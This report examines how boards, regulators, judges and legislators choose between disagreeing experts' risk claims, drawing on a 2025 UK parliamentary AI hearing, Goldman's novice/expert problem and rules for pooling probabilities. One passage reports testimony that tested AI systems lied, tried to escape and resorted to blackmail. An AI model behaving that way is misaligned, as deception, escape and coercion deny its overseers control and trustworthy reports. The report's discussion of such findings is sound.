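# How boards, regulators and judges weigh risk claims they cannot check themselves

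## The decision and the people who have to make it

People with no training in a technical subject make many of the decisions about its dangers. Company directors vote on products whose safety their own engineers dispute. Regulators set limits on chemicals, judges decide which scientists a jury may hear, and jurors decide whether a drug caused an injury. In this report, a decision-maker is someone who must act on a technical risk without being a specialist in it. Decision-makers rely mostly on risk claims, which are specialists' statements of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or both. When the specialists agree, a decision-maker can usually defer to them, which means accepting their judgment instead of forming one. When they disagree, the decision-maker has to choose which of them to defer to before deferring can settle the question.

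### A committee and two professors

On 17 December 2025 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two academics about artificial intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, works on AI safety. Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, studies how AI affects work and education. One member, Sir Desmond Swayne, had just received a book arguing that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. He had read only the introduction when he asked the witnesses to rate their concern from one to ten.

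The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records Yampolskiy's answer as "eleven". Mollick, who was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive, put himself at four or five but did not rule out disaster. He had said earlier that he had no way of measuring the chance, and he asked members not to let his five discourage them from listening to people who answered eleven.

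The two numbers are hard to compare because a scale of concern mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A person who thinks the end of the world is improbable may still answer five because it would be so bad. Yampolskiy remarked a little later that the witnesses' average concern was about eight. That average is correct, but it was neither man's view and can't be converted into a probability.

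### Three ways of being unable to evaluate a claim

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, supplied the terms that most later writers use for the members' difficulty. Esoteric statements belong to the specialists' field, and a non-expert cannot at present check whether they are true, whereas he can check exoteric statements. Goldman presumes that most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. He explains that a non-expert may not understand such a premise, typically because of its technical vocabulary, or may understand it and still have no means of telling whether it is true.

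M. Anthony Mills, in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*, illustrates two kinds of ignorance with an example adapted from the physicist Pierre Duhem. A visitor who knows no science enters a laboratory and sees an iron bar swing while a mirror on the bar throws a moving spot of light onto a ruler. The physicist tells him he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, but the visitor cannot connect this answer to what he saw. Mills then supposes that the visitor has taken some college physics and knows what resistance is and how the instruments work. When an instrument shows no reading, he still cannot tell whether it is faulty or there was nothing to detect, because that takes long practice with such equipment. Clear explanation removes the first kind of ignorance but does little for the second, which a well-briefed legislator probably still has.

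A third obstacle is that the decision-maker may be unable to tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion, even when the evidence is clear and sound. Yampolskiy told the committee that tests had shown existing AI systems lying, trying to escape and resorting to blackmail. A diligent member could read the test reports and satisfy herself that they were accurate, but still not know how much they imply about a far more capable future system. As Goldman notes, the expert who offers an argument will call the support strong, the opponent will commonly dispute it, and the novice is badly placed to judge who is right. She is also unlikely to know the standard objections or the replies to them.

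Laypeople can check some parts of many statements but need a specialist for the rest. Yampolskiy said that no leading AI company had published a paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence. A parliamentary clerk could search for such a document, but it would take a specialist to judge whether one with a promising title explained anything.

Some claims that outsiders cannot check also become checkable with time. Mollick recalled a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI insiders gave it 8%. No outsider could have judged those figures in 2022. By the time of the hearing, anyone could look up that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both reached gold in 2025. But the committee most needed to check the claim that nobody could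 control a superintelligent system, and that claim can be checked in this way only after somebody has built one.

### Whom to believe and what to do

Goldman's novice/two-expert problem is whether a non-expert can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He assumes that the non-expert lacks the time, money or ability to train in the field before the decision is due. The non-expert only has to find grounds for giving one view more credence, without accepting either outright, and Goldman lists five sources of such grounds, including the experts' arguments and their track records. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), a guide for Australian parliamentarians, similarly argues that people who cannot judge what to believe can still use everyday social judgment to decide who to believe.

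A committee member who came down firmly on one side of the technical argument would still not know how to vote. Mollick acknowledged this when he said that he did not "necessarily need to be right", because a small chance of destroying the world might justify action even if the sceptics had the better of the argument. How large that chance must be depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how severe the harm would be, and knowing more computer science does not settle either question.

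The witnesses' beliefs about the risk did not fully determine the policies they supported at the hearing. Yampolskiy and Mollick gave different estimates of the danger, but both said no when asked whether big technology companies could be trusted to regulate themselves. At the end, each was asked for two recommendations. Yampolskiy wanted the government to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a threat to national security and ban its development. Mollick wanted a fast-moving policy body that stays close to the newest systems, and public investment in a few beneficial uses such as tutoring. Their estimates explain only part of this difference. Mollick had told the committee that he mostly studies nearer harms, to work and society, and that these belong in a separate discussion. A member could accept everything Yampolskiy said about the danger and still doubt that a British ban would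 help, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. It would also be consistent to share Mollick's scepticism and support the ban as insurance.

Specialists have no special standing on this second question. Thomas and Buckmaster report the view that scientists have no special expertise on whether a course of action is right or just. Mills gives the example of a proposed nuclear power station, where the decision may require nuclear physicists but also engineers, lawyers, economists, elected officials and people who live nearby. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety, likewise leaves it to a government accountable to Parliament to choose which risks society should accept.

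People blur the two questions all the time. Mills observes that sceptics of Covid restrictions said there was no evidence that lockdowns and masks worked, instead of objecting only that they cost too much or limited liberty. He thinks their opponents made the matching mistake of treating the right policy as if it followed from the science. The danger for a decision-maker is a risk claim that includes a policy preference, so that accepting the estimate seems to mean accepting the remedy.

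The Joint Committee on Human Rights finished its inquiry without having to choose between its two witnesses. Alex Sobel, its chair by then, called AI's impact "hard to accurately predict", but the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) made firm proposals: an AI Bill, a single regulator, bans on some uses and prior approval for other high-risk systems. A member could support all of these whether the better answer in December had been eleven or five.

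### Who decides, and under what constraints

Decision-makers differ in the question they must answer, the time they have, the evidence they can demand and whether they must give reasons for their decisions. The courtroom entries below describe American practice, and the practices in the other entries vary between countries.

| Decision-maker | Question | Time | Power to obtain evidence | Duty to give reasons |
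|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Should the company go ahead, wait, or pay for a safeguard? | Often part of one meeting; delay costs money | Can order reports from managers and hire outside advisers | Minutes, normally private |
| Regulator | Does this product or activity meet the legal standard? | Months or years, sometimes with a legal deadline | Whatever statute grants | Usually must publish reasons that a court can review |
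| Legislator | Should the law change? | An afternoon per hearing, months per bill | Committees can call witnesses and often compel them | None for a vote; committees usually publish reports |
| Judge ruling on admissibility | Is this expert's testimony sound enough for the jury to hear? | A stage before or during trial | Mainly what the parties file; can appoint an expert | Usually explains the ruling, which a party can appeal |
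| Judge reviewing an agency | Did the agency stay within the law and reason adequately? | Months | Mainly the agency's own record | Written opinion |
| Juror | Has this party proved its case? | The length of the trial | Almost none | None |

A trial judge, a juror and a judge reviewing an agency's decision may all face the same piece of science, but each has a different job. A trial judge can admit an expert's testimony without finding it true. Goldman points out that admissibility and the weight a juror should give the testimony are separate questions, though courts link them by assuming that whatever jurors hear is likely to influence them. A judge reviewing an agency's decision asks whether the agency could reasonably have reached it on the record it had, so she might uphold a strict limit on a chemical even though she might also have upheld a looser one on the same evidence.

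Legislators have more freedom, and they can pay for expert help. The inquiry that heard Yampolskiy and Mollick began in July 2025 and reported in September 2026. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), members held ten oral sessions, received more than 70 written submissions and had a professor of law, ethics and informatics as special adviser. The government then had two months to respond. But legislators do not always get useful answers to their questions. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) describes a New York City Council hearing at which people who had worked in the industry testified that humanity could lose control of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were unable to tell the council how large that risk was.

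A regulator's powers depend almost entirely on its statute. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and has a strong scientific reputation, but it is not a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to new models before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from a company's. An institution can have the expertise to evaluate a risk claim but lack the power to obtain the evidence.

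Boards can usually see nearly everything the company has, but much of it reaches them through managers whose plans they are judging, and the company stands to profit if they decide one way. Access to inside information also doesn't ensure that people will foresee a product's effects. Mollick told the Joint Committee that, based on his conversations with the people behind ChatGPT, they had no idea before its release that it would disrupt education.

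The table doesn't show what happens when the decision-maker cannot make up her mind. A juror who finds the two experts equally convincing must decide against the side that bears the burden of proof. A regulator's doubt keeps a product off the market if it needs approval before sale, but leaves it on sale if the regulator must first prove harm. The prior approval that the Joint Committee recommended for high-risk AI would move those systems from the second arrangement to the first. Doubt would then keep a system off the market, but no one would be better at judging the science.

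### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

What happens after a decision is a poor test of whether the person decided well. Suppose a regulator hears from two groups of experts who disagree about the chance of a £50 million accident. One group puts it at 10%, the other at 1%. A safeguard that would certainly prevent the accident costs £1 million. The expected loss is £5 million on the first group's estimate, which makes the safeguard worth buying, but only £500,000 on the second's, which does not. The regulator has good grounds for trusting the first group, so she pays for the safeguard.

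She spends £1 million on the safeguard, and the year passes without an accident. Critics say the money was wasted, while her defenders say the safeguard worked. Even if the first camp was exactly right about the risk, there was a nine in ten chance of no accident without the safeguard. With a fully effective safeguard, there would be no accident whichever camp was right, so the year's outcome can't settle the dispute between her critics and defenders.

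If she had done nothing, she would have learned only slightly more from a quiet year. The first camp gave a quiet year a 90% chance and the second 99%, so if she began by thinking the camps equally likely to be right, she should afterwards favour the second by about 52 to 48. An accident would have been much more informative, moving her to about 91 to 9 in favour of the first camp, but it would have cost her £50 million. If the harm were one that nobody survives, nobody could learn from it.

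One gold medal does not prove that the Olympiad forecasters reasoned badly, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 tries. The medal is evidence for the insiders on that question, by roughly three and a half to one. Outcomes are a fair test only over many forecasts or decisions, and boards and parliaments seldom face the same grave risk twice. So we have to judge their decisions by what they knew, what they could have found out in the time they had, and whether the action made sense given both.

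### The kinds of evidence

Because single outcomes carry so little information, judging how well decision-makers handle risk claims takes several kinds of evidence. Philosophy and decision theory can establish what a non-expert could reasonably rely on, but not whether anyone does. Experiments can test that better. A researcher can show mock jurors the same trial with one feature of the expert changed and see whether the verdict changes, although the jurors know that nobody will go to prison or lose a company. Surveys and studies of working judges, officials and insurers cover people who do carry such responsibility, but often depend on those people's own accounts of how they decide.

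Court rulings come with written reasons and real consequences, but they cover only the disputes that somebody chose to litigate, and a judge's published reasons may not be the ones that persuaded her. Histories of past disputes, such as the one over the ozone layer, follow a decision from the first warning to the point where the science was much clearer. But there are few of these histories, historians tend to pick famous disputes, and readers already know the outcome. Company filings and hearing transcripts are the most direct source on AI, but also the thinnest. The transcript of 17 December records every question the members asked and every answer they got, but not what any of them believed by the end of the hearing.

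## What a non-expert can use to judge between experts

In papers published in 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople who rely on experts trust them blindly, because they do not have the experts' reasons. He didn't think laypeople should stop relying on experts, because he thought someone who believes a reliable expert can gain knowledge, even though she has no good reasons of her own for trusting that expert.

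Goldman accepts that a layperson lacks the expert's reasons for a claim, but he argues that her trust need not be blind, because she can still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good, or that one expert's are better than another's. One of his examples is a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If the driver opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he can conclude, without checking the traffic, that he should stop relying on the descriptions.

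Reasons to trust an expert are harder to find when two qualified people disagree. Some philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have grounds for doubt, but that applies equally to both experts, and they can't both be right. Goldman identifies five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert makes, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, each expert's interests and biases, and their track records.

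### Arguments

Goldman says a novice is directly justified in accepting an argument's conclusion when she has good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking they support the conclusion. This seldom happens, because a novice can't check most of the premises. She can get indirect justification from watching how the experts argue. Suppose one expert rebuts all of the other's evidence and gets no rebuttals in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but she can see whose points went unanswered. The best explanation may be that the expert who gave the rebuttals knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

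Goldman calls inferring expertise from performance in debate "very delicate". Quick, fluent answers may show that an expert has thought about the objections before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. The legal scholar Scott Brewer pointed out in 1998 that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay high prices for it, as in adversarial courts. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

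In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann gives little or no weight to how well someone performs in debate. Counting only good objections and correct answers could improve this test, but he doubts that non-experts could apply the improved version.

### Counting experts

Counting the experts on each side can mislead a novice who can't follow the argument, because some experts may only be repeating another's view. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. If he is wrong, they are all wrong, so a disciple's agreement gives the novice no further evidence that the guru is right.

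He makes this precise with Bayes' rule. Evidence should raise a person's confidence in a hypothesis H to the extent that the evidence is more probable if H is true than if H is false. When experts X and Y both believe H, that ratio is the product of two factors:

[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

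The left-hand factor is the value of X's opinion alone. Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if the right-hand factor is greater than one, meaning Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false. A disciple agrees with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a less devoted follower who would agree with X 80% of the time in either case.

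Two experts are conditionally independent when only the truth of the matter links their opinions, so that neither follows the other or a common source. Such experts will still often agree if both are usually right. Goldman requires only some conditional independence, but without it the second opinion adds no evidence to the first.

Suppose thirteen experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right two times in three. Ten say yes and three say no. Each independent answer doubles the odds in its favour, so a novice who started with no view and assumed all thirteen were independent would favour yes by 128 to 1. She then learns that nine of the ten followed the first. Those ten now count as one expert, who doubles the odds of yes. The three who said no did reach their answers independently, so together they multiply the odds of no by eight. She should now favour no by 4 to 1.

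The three dissenters would still outweigh the majority if the followers were slightly independent. Suppose each follower would agree with the first expert 90% of the time when he was right and 80% of the time when he was wrong. Each follower would still be right two times in three, but each one's agreement would multiply the odds of yes by only 1.125. The first expert would need twelve such followers, rather than nine, to outweigh the dissenters.

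Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add evidence by agreeing with a first. The second expert may have run a separate experiment, or may have listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws the first had not considered, and still found them sound. Goldman thinks novices can often expect scientists to criticise each other like this, so near-unanimity usually deserves weight. When opinion divides more evenly, he thinks the size of each group matters less than how reliable its members are and how independently they reached their views. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we should presume independence until we have evidence against it. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often pick up their views from the same third parties.

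David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007) rejects the non-independence principle, the claim that a follower's opinion adds nothing to the leader's. Coady argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He defends, with qualifications, siding with the majority of experts.

Followers should count in at least one common situation, when the novice doesn't know how good the leader is. In the example above, she already knew. Suppose instead that she thinks he is equally likely to be excellent, meaning right nine times in ten, or to be right only half the time. Each colleague who knows his work is twice as likely to follow him if he is excellent. If nine of them separately decide to do so, she can be almost sure that he is excellent. His yes then gives odds of nearly 9 to 1 in favour of the claim, just enough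 to outweigh the three dissenters' 8 to 1 against it. Goldman's formula allows for this, since such colleagues are more likely to agree with the leader when he is right, but his guru example makes it easy to miss.

A thousand more followers would hardly change the result, though. Their support can be evidence that the leader is reliable, but he would still be right no more than nine times in ten. If each of them joined because the others had, their support would not even be evidence of his reliability. Economists call this an information cascade, and Coady uses their work on it to explain what he thinks is true in Goldman's principle.

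### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners award a degree when they think the candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the discipline behind it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that credentials were common in the mental health professions but that there was much less evidence of expertise.

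Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist before he disputed that a virus causes AIDS. Levy observes that in disputes that last for years, both sides usually have people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. A novice could ask a third party to rate the two experts, but she would then have to decide whether to trust the rater.

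An expert's interests are easier to find out about. Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may mostly pay for analyses of drugs they expect to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that their analysts were biased. But company-sponsored analyses so rarely reach unfavourable conclusions that readers learn little when one doesn't.

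A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete for money with neighbouring fields may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. If they do, the colleagues and certifying bodies that a novice would consult are likely to have the same bias.

The two sides also tend to accuse each other of bias. Climate contrarians, for example, say climate scientists depend on grants and the approval of their peers. Levy does not think the pressures on the two sides are equal, but he thinks a novice who is really in doubt will struggle to compare them. The tobacco industry made the comparison harder by funding sound research into real but rare causes of lung cancer, so that its money did not look obviously corrupting.

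### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. She can use them even though she lacks the knowledge to check an expert's answers when they are given, because esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, can become exoteric, or checkable by anyone, as the forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad did. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge or method, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

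A non-expert can also judge experts by their repairs and cures. A customer can see that the air conditioning works again, and because there were thousands of possible remedies, the mechanic probably didn't find the right one by guessing. Experts who prove themselves can vouch for their trainees and colleagues, so the good records of a few can give non-experts reason to trust many others.

A novice can rarely get hold of an expert's record. A juror, for example, cannot investigate the witnesses. Grundmann adds that judging experts by their record suits only sciences that make predictions, and that many predictions come true in laboratories, where a layperson cannot understand the results.

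Levy's example of a mechanic is closer to the position of a risk adviser. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but that is not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a year without an accident is not good evidence that the safeguard a regulator paid for was needed.

Even perfect records can mislead. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once a round for 100 rounds, revised her beliefs with some random error, and had her forecasts scored for everyone to see. When the scientists used only their own tosses, recognition increasingly went to those with the most accurate beliefs.

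Huang then let most of the scientists also shift their beliefs towards those of the top scorers. Average accuracy fell, and recognition became a much weaker guide to who was accurate. Some scientists had good early scores by luck, and the others copied them. Everyone's forecasts were then so alike that later scores hardly distinguished good judges from bad. Accuracy improved greatly if the scientists waited until the 51st toss before listening to each other. It improved less if half of them chose at random whom to listen to.

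This is a very simple model, and Huang acknowledges that a similar one, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to consult, gave a more favorable result. Still, it gives boards a reason to be wary of hiring the field's most admired scientist and relying on that person alone.

### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge testimony on whether people are warming the climate.

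Matthew Bennett's *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (2022) sets out Elizabeth Anderson's four criteria for non-experts. The first is credentials, with active researchers in the relevant field ranking above people who only have a degree in it. The second is honesty, and warning signs include conflicts of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. The third is whether the expert is accountable to other researchers. "Dialogic irrationality", which includes repeating a claim as if nobody had objected to it, counts against the expert. The fourth is whether the experts who pass these tests agree, which non-experts can find out from surveys of the field or reports from national academies.

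Critics mostly accept these as marks of a good expert but doubt that laypeople can recognise them. Johnny Brennan worries about experts who make claims outside their own subject, such as William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are changing the climate. Levy replies that even this case is not simple, because climate science draws heavily on physics. Melissa Lane observes that credentials help separate scientists from cranks but do not help when several disciplines claim expertise on the same question, as when eminent specialists from different fields disagreed about sending children to school during a pandemic.

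Bennett defends most of the list, though he concedes that few novices could use a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. His own objection is that the criteria do not tell a novice whether to follow an expert's recommendations. In his example, a patient with breast cancer accepts everything her doctor tells her about the treatments, but she might still have good reason to reject the doctor's recommendation if the doctor does not understand what matters most to her. For people from a community that expert institutions have long excluded, agreement among experts may even be a sign that the experts' values differ from theirs.

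The criteria are still in use. A paper from the Reuters Institute (2026) discusses them in a chapter for journalists about whom to trust. But Anderson showed they were easy to apply in a case where a large field had already reached a consensus that anyone could look up. When the qualified experts disagree, the final criterion can't be used to choose between them, and the other three can only rule out unsuitable witnesses.

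### Is there a general solution?

Brewer argues that the rule of law requires intellectual due process, which means that a decision made on arbitrary grounds is not legally justified. A judge or juror who must choose between two scientists she cannot assess seems to be choosing arbitrarily, even if she happens to be right. Sceptics conclude that when scientific experts conflict, non-experts can never justifiably prefer one to another.

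Gustavo Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, accepts that no criterion or set of criteria works in every case. But he thinks it was a mistake to look for one, because what makes testimony reliable varies between kinds of testimony, and within one kind over time. This is a good answer to the claim that jurors never have solid grounds for choosing between experts, since a juror may have them in one trial and not in the next. It is less help to the juror, who still has to work out whether she has such grounds in her own trial.

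Levy would abandon the problem altogether. He agrees that Goldman's sources are real signs of reliability and that people use them, but he denies that they can show a person who trusts the wrong experts that she should trust others. For example, a novice should count agreement among experts only if they are independent enough of each other. But scientists constantly and properly rely on their colleagues, and how much they should do so varies between specialties, so only a specialist can tell when they rely too much. Levy compares the novice to an expert who passes judgment on someone else's field, except that the novice has less training. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing and regard the resulting judgments as unreliable.

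Levy argues that, in practice, people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities and scientific academies will trust the climate scientists they endorse. Climate sceptics reason the same way but start by trusting different institutions, so telling them to check credentials will not change their minds. Levy would prefer to improve the signals that everyone relies on. Trade associations and stock exchanges once helped buyers deal with sellers they did not know, and he thinks we urgently need something similar for knowledge.

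Levy's argument is most convincing for long public disputes in which one side has learned to imitate expertise. He says himself that track records would usually have settled these disputes already if they could. A board or a parliamentary committee has more to work with than a newspaper reader, because it can demand documents and hire an adviser. It also needs less than Levy supposes, since Goldman was asking only for a reason to favour one side. But the choice of adviser will normally depend on trust in the institution that trained or employed her.

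Grundmann argues that a layperson can't first identify the experts by their agreement, because she would need to know already whose agreement to count. He therefore relies on the scientific community to select its own members, through training, open competition and a readiness to hear different views, and then on the consensus among them. A layperson should withdraw that trust if she learns that the selection has gone wrong, as it did in Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko.

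### A young field and a harm that has never happened

Astronomy and climate science are old, large fields, but people who have to act on a new danger may hear from a few dozen specialists who trained together, read the same papers and disagree about an event that has never occurred. Most of Goldman's sources of evidence are weaker in these conditions.

Counting the experts on each side is the least reliable way to judge between them. Experts share teachers and data, and a count of their opinions largely reflects who chose to do the work. People who already think a danger is grave are more likely to make a career of studying it, so most of those who study it would probably call it grave whether or not it was. Likewise, few people would join a company to build something they expected to end in disaster.

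A decision-maker can learn more than a count of experts shows by asking each one what evidence first persuaded them, whether they held the view before entering the field, and what has changed their mind since. A non-expert can discover that five estimates all come from one dataset, or that six signatories had the same supervisor, although Levy is right that it takes expertise to say how much reliance on colleagues is too much.

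Credentials are also less informative when a harm has not happened, because there are no degrees in it. The experts come from neighbouring subjects, as in the situation Lane described. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) distinguishes being an expert from having authority on a particular question, which also depends on how well-founded the person's belief about that question is. A computer scientist might know a great deal about how AI systems learn but have no special authority on whether governments could shut one down. Non-experts can't use Grundmann's fallback, the consensus of a well-run science, until the field has reached a consensus.

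No expert can have a track record of predicting the harm itself, though some may have a short one on earlier steps, such as the forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose a specialist has made six yes-or-no predictions and got four right. Someone who is right two times in three is only 1.4 times as likely to produce that record as someone who is guessing. With twenty right out of thirty, the ratio would still be only about five and a half. Luck is also easy to mistake for skill, since about two in every twenty guessers would get at least five out of six right. It is also unclear how far success on one question carries over to another. Huang asks whether a record of building electric cars is evidence about building electric helicopters, and a person who foresees what a technology will be able to do may be no better than others at foreseeing the damage.

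Evidence about experts' interests is more reliable, because who pays whom can be a matter of record even in a new field. It often gives reason to doubt both sides, since companies have products to sell and their critics may have books to sell or grants to win. The most useful testimony may come from people who speak against their own interests, such as an engineer who risks her job by warning about her employer's product. She has no financial motive for the warning, though she may have a grievance.

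A committee can also judge experts by how they argue. It can ask each expert to reply in writing to the other's best objection, which removes the advantage of being quick and charming. Its staff can then check whether each reply describes the objection fairly and addresses it. These checks would expose an evasive or dishonest witness, but two honest, well-qualified specialists who disagreed would both pass, leaving the committee with two different estimates of the risk.

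## From conflicting risk estimates to a decision

A decision-maker with two conflicting estimates can sometimes act without deciding which to believe. The regulator in the first section could pay £1 million for a safeguard that would certainly prevent a £50 million accident. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of the accident at 10%, the other puts it at 0.1%, and she trusts both equally.

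### The threshold for action

A precaution that costs C and fully prevents a loss L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. The regulator's threshold is £1 million divided by £50 million, or 2%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses the same rule to decide when a person should check an answer that may be faulty. A 30% chance of a fault justifies a check that costs 20% of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, but not one that costs 40%.

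For many precautions, the regulator's decision is the same whichever camp is right, even though their figures differ by a factor of a hundred. A £25,000 safeguard has a threshold of 0.05%, which is below both estimates, so she should buy it. At £6 million the threshold is 12%, above both, and she should refuse. The dispute affects her decision only if the price is between £50,000 and £5 million.

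If the safeguard costs £1 million, she has to judge how likely each camp is to be right, but she doesn't have to work out which is more likely. Assuming one of them is right, she should buy the safeguard if she gives the first camp at least about a one in five chance, even if she thinks the second camp is four times as likely to be right.

She can also work out how much a study that was certain to settle the dispute would be worth to her. If it showed that the second camp was right, she would keep her £1 million and accept an expected loss of £50,000, leaving her £950,000 better off than if she had spent it. The chance of that result is even, so the study would be worth up to £475,000, provided it finished before the decision was due.

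The simple rule's 2% threshold would double to 4% if the safeguard worked only half the time. A company should probably act on risks below 2% if a £50 million loss would bankrupt it, because that loss would be worse for it than fifty separate losses of £1 million.

### Two averages, two decisions

If the regulator wants a single figure, the obvious choice is the plain average of 10% and 0.1%, about 5%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 0.1% chance is odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 95, or a probability of about 1%. If her threshold for buying the safeguard is 2%, she should buy it under the first method and refuse it under the second, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

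*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that an average means little when the choice of scale is arbitrary. Averaging temperatures gives the same result in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but averaging estimates of an earthquake's severity gives different results on linear and logarithmic scales. The regulator has the same problem, because taking the geometric mean of the odds amounts to averaging them on a logarithmic scale.

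Tammet and his co-authors argue that the right method depends on what the figures mean. The plain average is correct when the figures describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the overall chance is 55%. The geometric mean is exactly right under more unusual conditions, such as when two experts start from even odds, see independent evidence and both exaggerate by squaring the odds it justifies, reporting 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

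Few people would start from even odds on a rare accident. The regulator's position is closer to the Cambridge case because she thinks one camp has the right theory but can't tell which. The plain average therefore suits her better, though it would suit her less well if both camps had made noisy estimates from the same theory.

Neither average is right when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose accidents of this type happen 1% of the time, and two experts who know this each examine different evidence and estimate the risk at 10%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 11. If the two sets of evidence are conditionally independent, together they multiply the odds by 121, which raises the probability to 55%, whereas either average would give 10%.

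In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, several rules for combining estimates led to the same decisions when the threshold was 50%, because the combined estimates always fell on the same side of it. With independent evidence and a threshold of 20%, using the wrong rule raised avoidable costs by about a tenth. Decisions about serious risks usually have thresholds far below 50%, where the choice of rule can matter.

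The two averages also respond differently to extreme claims. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the geometric method, unlike the plain average, gives real weight to experts' very low probabilities. If the second camp said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the plain average would stay at 5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about one in 95,000. An expert could therefore bring the geometric mean close to zero by giving a low enough probability. Similarly, a camp that says 10% keeps the plain average at 5% or more, whatever the other camp says.

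### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to distrust very small numbers. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the probability the reader needs is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

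Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be by far the most likely explanation.

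A one in a thousand chance that an analysis is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one and ten biomedical papers in a thousand if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which put the chance of creating a destructive form of matter below two in a billion a year. The analysis had about thirty steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

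Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in that argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been left to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flaw in a safety argument therefore does not prove danger, and most of the dispute is about how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed.

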